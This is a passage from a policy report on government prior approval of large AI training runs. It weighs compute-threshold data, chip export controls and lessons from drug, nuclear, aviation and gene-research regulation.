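The compute estimates are also too imprecise to reveal a cluster of models just below a threshold. Garicano and colleagues show that random errors in measuring firm size smooth out the bulge below a threshold, and that errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a logarithmic scale make it almost impossible to see. Epoch AI's most reliable estimates should be within a factor of three of the true value 90% of the time, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.67. Even if ten developers had all stopped at exactly 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the estimates for their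 models would be scattered from about 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26.

Many models have no estimate of their training compute. Epoch AI's list of notable models includes only those that meet at least one criterion, such as a training cost above $1 million or more than a million monthly users, and new models can take months to appear. Leading developers often keep their compute secret for commercial reasons. If those close to a threshold are the most secretive, the data will lack the models that matter most for this question. That would be hard to prove, but the rise in mergers with no published price shows that it can happen.

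Some developers stay below a threshold for reasons unrelated to the law. GPT-5, for example, may well have stayed below 10^26 FLOP. No American law imposed duties at that level when OpenAI released the model in August 2025, because Trump had revoked Biden's order and California had not yet passed SB 53. A more likely reason is that OpenAI was getting better results from reinforcement learning than from a larger pre-training run.

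Even perfect data would reveal little about how firms would respond to prior approval, because existing laws don't require it. A developer that only has to notify the government faces no risk of refusal and no wait for review, only the cost of complying. If that cost is $5 million, then on the earlier assumption about the value of extra compute, only developers planning a run within about 1.4% of the threshold would gain by shrinking the run. xAI trained Grok-3 with more than four times the compute threshold in Biden's executive order, at least partly while the order was in force. This fits the model's prediction for a developer that only has to file a report, but it isn't evidence that xAI would have done the same if it had needed approval.

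The EU's threshold is also hard to learn from because the duties for models above 10^25 FLOP began only in August 2025. The roughly 30 such models that existed that April could at most show developers preparing for the duties. Kumar and Manning suggest that rules like the EU's might make companies less willing to release covered models. A developer could then train the model it had planned and sell it elsewhere, without changing the size of its runs. To avoid an approval rule, it would also have to move the run abroad, which is much harder.

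An authority could collect better evidence than outsiders can. It could ask developers in confidence for their plans six months before each run, then compare those plans with what they trained. If it raised the threshold from 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, it could check whether the cluster of runs moved too, as Kepler and colleagues did with the merger threshold. It could also compare newly exempt runs with larger runs that still needed approval, as Wollmann did with mergers. These methods would need years of data, so the authority should start collecting it while developers only have to notify. Otherwise it will have no record of what they planned before they needed approval.

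### Did chip controls make Chinese developers more efficient?

Chinese developers have faced a tighter limit on compute than any training law now in force. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which it could sell in China until the rules tightened in October 2023.

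DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 H800 GPUs. The model has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta had used more than eleven times as much compute for Llama 3.1 405B a few months earlier, yet DeepSeek reported that V3 outperformed it on most of its tests.

There is some direct evidence that the controls shaped this work. DeepSeek's engineers have explained that they avoided splitting individual layers of the model across chips during training because the H800's slower links made that inefficient. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem but the ban on advanced chips was.

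But this doesn't show that the controls made Chinese developers more efficient overall. DeepSeek saved the most computation by using only a small part of the model for each token, and Google and the French company Mistral had used the same approach without facing any shortage of legal chips. Efficiency was improving everywhere, and a company behind the leaders can learn from what they have already tried. Testing the effect of the controls would require a comparison with similar Chinese developers that could buy all the chips they wanted, and there weren't any. The controls probably influenced which problems DeepSeek's engineers worked on, but it is still unknown whether the engineers made progress any faster as a result.

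Requiring approval for training would create a different incentive from chip controls, which make computation scarce for everything a company does, from experiments to serving customers. A developer that stays below a training threshold keeps all its chips and can use them to run more experiments or to run its models for longer on each question. It therefore has far more computing power than DeepSeek had for finding better methods.

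If Calder gives up its run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP and stays at 10^26, it will need training methods three times as efficient to get the same abilities. At the rates Epoch AI cites, between 1.8 and 5.3 times a year, this would take between eight and 22 months. In the meantime, Calder would fall behind rivals that had applied for consent. But unless the authority had lowered the threshold by then, Calder could train a model as capable as the one it had given up without officials examining it.

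## What has prior approval done to development in other industries?

Prior approval has slowed development in several industries, but it is often hard to tell by how much. Governments tend to tighten approval rules just after an accident, when firms and their customers are becoming more cautious anyway. The most thorough research is on medicines. After Congress strengthened the American approval law in 1962, the number of new drugs reaching the market fell by more than half, and economists still disagree about how much of that fall the law caused.

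### New drugs after 1962

Before 1962, a manufacturer had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, and could begin sales if the FDA did not object within sixty days. The 1962 amendments ended this automatic approval and required proof that a drug worked. They also made manufacturers file a plan, with the results of animal tests, before giving a new drug to people. The FDA could stop a trial or order changes to it.

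This control over trials is the closest medical parallel to consent for a training run, because officials judge a plan. Congress added it after the disaster caused by thalidomide, a sedative that led to severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had rightly kept the drug off the American market, but the agency's veto over sales did not cover experimental use. According to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, doctors had already received more than 2.5 million tablets for that purpose. About 20,000 Americans took the drug, and ten babies had deformities after their mothers received it this way.

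In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Peltzman counted new chemical entities, which are drugs containing a compound never sold before. An average of 41.5 a year reached the American market from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many would have appeared without the 1962 amendments, he fitted a model to the years 1948 to 1962, using the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole fall to the amendments.

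Having fewer new drugs would do little harm if the missing ones didn't work. Peltzman reasoned that if manufacturers had been fooling doctors before 1962, demand for a typical new drug should have dropped over its first few years as doctors learned the truth. He found little sign of this. According to Seidman's summary, Peltzman estimated savings of about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, against losses of $300–400 million from fewer new drugs and less information about them, and $50 million from weaker competition. He compared the net loss to a tax of 5–10% on drug purchases.

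These figures leave out safety. Peltzman estimated the safety effects separately, but he had to guess how many disasters the law would prevent and how many major advances it would delay, and Seidman calls that analysis highly speculative. Someone who thinks the law prevented another thalidomide disaster can accept these figures and still support it.

### How much of the decline did the law cause?

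The main weakness of Peltzman's method is that it attributes to the law everything the model can't explain, and the model is based on only 15 years of data. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas list other possible causes in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. Chemists may have used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s. Better methods of detecting side effects may have led companies to do more testing regardless of the law. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and manufacturers. Stanley Lebergott, an economist, told Congress that the number of adventurous new drugs would have fallen even if the entire FDA staff had done no work.

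The FDA at first said instead that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same. The sales figures make this hard to believe. Drugs introduced from 1957 to 1961 made up 20% of prescription drug sales at the end of that period, while those introduced from 1967 to 1971 made up only 5.5% at the end of theirs. If only trivial drugs had disappeared, the fall should have been much smaller.

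Martin Baily had earlier tried to separate the effect of regulation from the exhaustion of easy discoveries. His estimate, based on data up to 1969, implied that the new rules made a drug 3.8 times as expensive to develop. When Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data, exhaustion no longer had a statistically significant effect, and the estimate for regulation implied that it made a drug almost ten times as expensive. The estimate changed too much with five more years of data to be reliable.

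Britain has been proposed as a comparison for the decline in new American drugs. British companies worked with the same science, and thalidomide had harmed many British families, but Britain didn't require proof that a drug worked until 1971. Fewer new drugs appeared in Britain too, which suggests that American law didn't cause all of the American decline. However, American companies had invented many of the drugs sold in Britain, so the American rules may have caused part of the British decline.

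To limit this problem, Grabowski and colleagues compared the number of drugs that each country's own industry discovered with what it spent on research. They assumed that regulation caused none of the decline in British productivity. If it caused some, their estimate of the American law's effect is too low. American productivity still fell further than British productivity. The law therefore probably caused a large part of the American decline, but Peltzman's claim that it caused the whole decline is too strong.

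How officials used their powers also mattered. The Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* reports that the FDA approved no new drugs for high blood pressure from 1963 to 1973, while new ones continued to appear in Britain. New managers in the responsible FDA division later helped clear the backlog, which suggests that the statute alone had not caused the delay.

Applications also grew much longer. Parke-Davis filed 27 pages for a drug in 1938, 430 for another in 1958 and more than 72,000 for a third in 1968. These were different kinds of drug, and some of the growth probably began before the amendments took effect, since the company had already needed 12,370 pages for a contraceptive in 1962. The cost of preparing such applications can also change which drugs companies develop, since a company may never recover it on a drug for a rare disease.

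### Decisions made just before a deadline

In 1992 Congress tried to speed up the FDA's drug reviews. Drug companies would pay fees, the agency would use the money to hire more reviewers, and it would have deadlines for its decisions. The deadlines later became six months for priority drugs and ten months for most others.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. After the FDA found errors in the data, Carpenter and his colleagues published corrected figures. In those figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later needed the FDA's most serious warning or left the market, compared with 5% of the 226 other drugs (KFF Health News, *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*).

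That is about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second, so a few mistakes could change the result considerably. Carpenter admitted that the first version had missed four or five serious warnings, though he said the FDA had missed many too. If five more drugs in the second group had needed a warning, its rate would have been 7% instead of 5%, and the gap would have been smaller but still large.

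*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found the same pattern in data covering more years and explains how a deadline could cause it. A missed deadline is obvious at once, and Congress may cut the agency's budget in response, but the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear and may never be traced to the decision. Officials therefore have a reason to hurry the last part of a review, when they would normally consult outside advisers and settle the warnings on the label.

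Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli dispute the 2012 study's result in *Time Enough for Safety*. They corrected what they considered clear errors in the data, added factors the study had left out, and found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and later safety problems. All three worked at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer, but that doesn't make their corrections wrong. The American evidence is too fragile to show that formal deadlines made drugs less safe.

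*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examines thousands of drug approvals in the United States, Europe and Asia. December accounted for 15% of approvals in the United States and 21% in the other places studied, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose just before Thanksgiving in the United States and just before Lunar New Year in China, Japan and South Korea, but neither holiday had this effect elsewhere. The pattern is hard to explain by differences between the drugs, and officials seem to have been trying to finish pending work before a break.

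Drugs approved in these rushes had more reports of serious side effects, including deaths. These drugs did not seem more complex than others, and companies had not timed their applications to arrive in the rush. But popular drugs generate more reports because more people take them, and the data don't show how many patients benefited from getting a drug sooner. Cohen and colleagues accept that hurrying approvals might do good if regulators are normally too cautious. Their rough estimate of 1,400 to 9,000 lives lost each year counts only the harm.

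They suggest that regulators review some approvals from busy periods a second time before making them final. That would suit a training authority that gives consent in stages. If officials approved Calder's pre-training in a rush on 23 December, they could re-examine the decision before the reinforcement learning began, without stopping the chips.

### The first applicant in a category

A company with a new kind of product may wait longer for approval because officials have to work out what evidence to ask for. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, tested this on high-risk medical devices, such as heart implants, by comparing the first device in each category with those that followed. The first took 34% (7.2 months) longer to get approval. She estimated that a delay of this length added at least 7% to the cost of bringing such a device to market.

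The delay had little to do with how new the technology was. Reviews became much shorter once the FDA had published guidelines on the evidence it wanted for that kind of device. Small companies were also less likely to be first in a category, perhaps because they were less able to afford the wait. The comparison's main weakness is that it covers only devices that won approval. If some companies gave up during a long first review, pioneers bore a greater burden than Stern measured.

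Being first is sometimes an advantage. Earlier studies of medicines, which Stern cites, found that the first drugs in a group were often approved faster than later ones. Patients with no other treatment can put strong pressure on officials to act. The FDA authorised its first Covid-19 vaccine for emergency use three weeks after the application, although no approved vaccine had used the same technology. The agency had told manufacturers months earlier what evidence it would want.

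An AI authority could do the same by publishing its tests before it received the first application. Suppose the authority normally takes 60 days to decide, and Calder's run is the first to use a new training method. A 34% longer review would add about 20 days and cost Calder up to $48 million in idle chips. Writing guidelines in advance would cost the authority far less, even if it had to revise them every few months.

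### What licensing did to nuclear reactors

Government approval is only one of several causes of the high cost of American nuclear power. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) uses five decades of American data to identify which parts of a plant became more expensive and why. More than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radioactive material inside after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase.

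This study is the best for this purpose because it traces costs to their causes instead of comparing totals before and after a new rule. But it can't fully separate those causes. For example, a plant may need more supervisors because workers are inexperienced or because the regulator wants records of every weld. The study also examines safety rules and construction together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of waiting for a licence.

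The owners of the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia applied for a licence to build and run two new reactors in 2008, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) granted it in 2012. The reactors began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and the project cost more than twice the original estimate. Most of the overrun came after the approval, and a faster licence would not have fixed the problems on the construction site. Regulation still contributed, because a new rule on aircraft crashes had forced the designers to change the building around the reactor.

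Under an older licensing system, a company needed one permit to build a nuclear reactor and another licence to run it, so it could spend billions before learning whether it could sell any power. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost more than $5 billion and never operated commercially, because state and local officials refused to take part in evacuation planning. In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission introduced a combined licence that settled most questions before construction began.

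If AI training is approved in stages, a late refusal can waste most of the money spent, as happened with the Shoreham nuclear plant. Calder might lose less because it could reuse its pre-trained model after a refusal, whereas a finished reactor can't be moved to a safer site.

Recent American reforms to nuclear licensing have aimed to speed it up. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 lowered fees for developers of advanced reactors and told the NRC to work more efficiently. In May 2025 Trump ordered the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. That December its staff finished the safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming, an unfamiliar design, in about 18 months instead of the 27 originally scheduled. Nobody can yet tell whether the faster review was as good, because the reactor has not operated.

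Approval can also be much less of an obstacle than price. The NRC certified NuScale's small reactor in January 2023, after years of review. By November, the customers for its first American plant had abandoned the project as the expected cost of its electricity rose.

### How Boeing reviewed the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration has to approve an aircraft design before airlines can use it, but it doesn't have enough engineers to check every part. It therefore lets some of the manufacturer's employees check parts of the design on its behalf. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, several official inquiries examined this arrangement.

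In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that the FAA convened, reported in 2019 that FAA staff had not fully understood this change. The information was scattered across several documents, and nobody had assessed the system as a whole. The panel thought FAA staff would probably have examined the software more closely if they had understood the change.

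A House committee's 2020 report added evidence of pressure on the Boeing employees who did the checking on the FAA's behalf. Boeing paid their salaries and controlled their careers. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the respondents who did this work said they had experienced potential undue pressure.

An important limitation of the inquiries is that they studied one aircraft because it had crashed, without comparing it to a similar aircraft that the FAA had reviewed without Boeing's help. A special committee of the Department of Transportation concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that delegation was essential to it. It also found no reason to think the MAX would have been safer if the FAA had treated it as a completely new design. The FAA had relied partly on delegated checks to approve many aircraft with excellent safety records.

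In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over who does the checking and required manufacturers to disclose more about critical systems. That was sensible, because the worst failure was that officials didn't know what had changed. Delegation didn't save Boeing time in the end either, since American authorities kept the MAX out of passenger service for 20 months, which cost the company billions of dollars.

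An AI authority would face the same temptation, since developers employ many of the people best able to judge a training run. The authority could let Calder's staff or a paid auditor check records and security, but make containment decisions itself. Calder should also have to report any change that makes its approved safety case out of date, such as giving the model a new tool during reinforcement learning.

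### How gene-splicing research became routine

Research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, is the best example of officials relaxing control as they learned more. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments because nobody knew whether altered bacteria could spread disease. After a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines barred NIH-funded researchers from doing the most worrying experiments and required approval or special laboratories for many others. An NIH advisory committee considered difficult cases one at a time.

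Two NIH scientists, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, then led a project to test the danger directly. The researchers put DNA from a mouse virus into a weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* and exposed mice to the altered bacteria, which were far less infectious than the virus. In 1979 the NIH began exempting whole classes of experiment, and by the early 1980s most work with that strain no longer needed case-by-case approval.

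Scientists have since done enormous numbers of such experiments without the epidemics some people feared. This is better evidence for the exemptions than the safe years before 1979, which might have been safe only because of the precautions. But the case shows what happened to one kind of research after good evidence arrived, and there was no comparison country where scientists did the same work without controls from the start.

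Other uses of the technology took much longer to become routine. In 1982, scientists at the University of California asked for permission to spray plants with bacteria they had altered to reduce frost damage. The NIH committee approved the test in 1983, but a lawsuit and further government reviews delayed it until 1987. Experience with sealed laboratories had not persuaded people that releasing altered bacteria outdoors was safe.

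Experience can also mislead, as gene therapy shows. In 1997 the NIH gave up its power to approve individual trials, leaving approval to the FDA. Two years later Jesse Gelsinger, who was 18, died in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The NIH committee had approved that trial in 1995 without identifying the danger, so the looser rules alone don't explain his death.

### Which findings apply to AI training?

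Most evidence about medicines concerns decisions that officials make after human trials, when extra time lets them study more of the results. Extra time helps less before pre-training, when officials would be judging a plan, so a tight deadline does less harm there than before reinforcement learning. The recombinant DNA guidelines and the FDA's control over trials are better parallels for the decision to approve pre-training, because both also involved judging plans.

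FDA officials also see many more cases than an AI authority would. Cohen and colleagues had 3,312 American approvals to study, while an AI authority might receive a few dozen applications a year. Suppose runs approved near a deadline caused trouble 15% of the time and other runs only 5% of the time. The authority would need about 140 runs in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At 68 applications a year, that would take at least four years, and developers might be using different methods by then.

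Once officials have approved one heart implant, dozens of companies can benefit from what the officials learned. At the frontier of AI, there are few developers and almost every run is the first of its kind, so the same few companies may usually face the extra delay that Stern found for first devices. They could withstand a long wait more easily than small device makers, but they would lose more of their lead. If the largest training runs grew fivefold each year, they would grow by a factor of 2.6 in the 7.2 months that the first device in a category lost.

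Patents also protect a drug company from direct copies while it waits for approval. A rival AI developer can train a model with similar abilities in the meantime, so the same delay may affect which company leads more than it would in the drug industry. This is a reason not to apply Peltzman's estimate to AI. The drop of more than half in new drugs came from a different kind of law, in an industry where companies needed years of human trials to comply.

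Other technologies can also do harm before release. Thalidomide harmed Americans without ever going on sale in the United States, and biologists worried about bacteria escaping from laboratories long before anyone had a product. AI differs more in how hard it is to undo a mistake. Officials can take a dangerous drug off the market, but they can't recover a model's weights after someone has stolen and copied them. A wrong approval may therefore do much more harm in AI than in medicine, so it may be worth giving up more to avoid one.

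The finding that deadlines change when regulators decide should apply to AI, because it holds in many countries and under different rules. The evidence that rushed decisions are less safe is weaker, because the American studies disagree and the international one relies on reports of side effects. The lesson of the 737 MAX probably applies more strongly to AI than to aircraft, because AI developers know much more about their systems than any regulator does and can change a training method within days.

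Drug companies also responded to the 1962 law by changing where they launched products. Grabowski and colleagues report that a growing share of drugs discovered in America reached Britain before the United States, or never reached the American market. This change took years, partly because the law restricted exports of drugs the FDA had not yet approved. An AI developer could probably rent chips or release a model abroad much sooner.

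The hope that experience will make approval routine is the least certain to carry over to AI. Biologists relaxed their rules after testing a weakened strain of bacteria that laboratories everywhere continued to use. AI developers replace their models every few months, and a new one can behave worse than the last, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra. Experience could still make parts of the review routine, such as checking how quickly a developer can stop a run, because Calder can use the same shutdown system for several models. But as long as training methods kept changing, officials would have to examine how each new model behaves.
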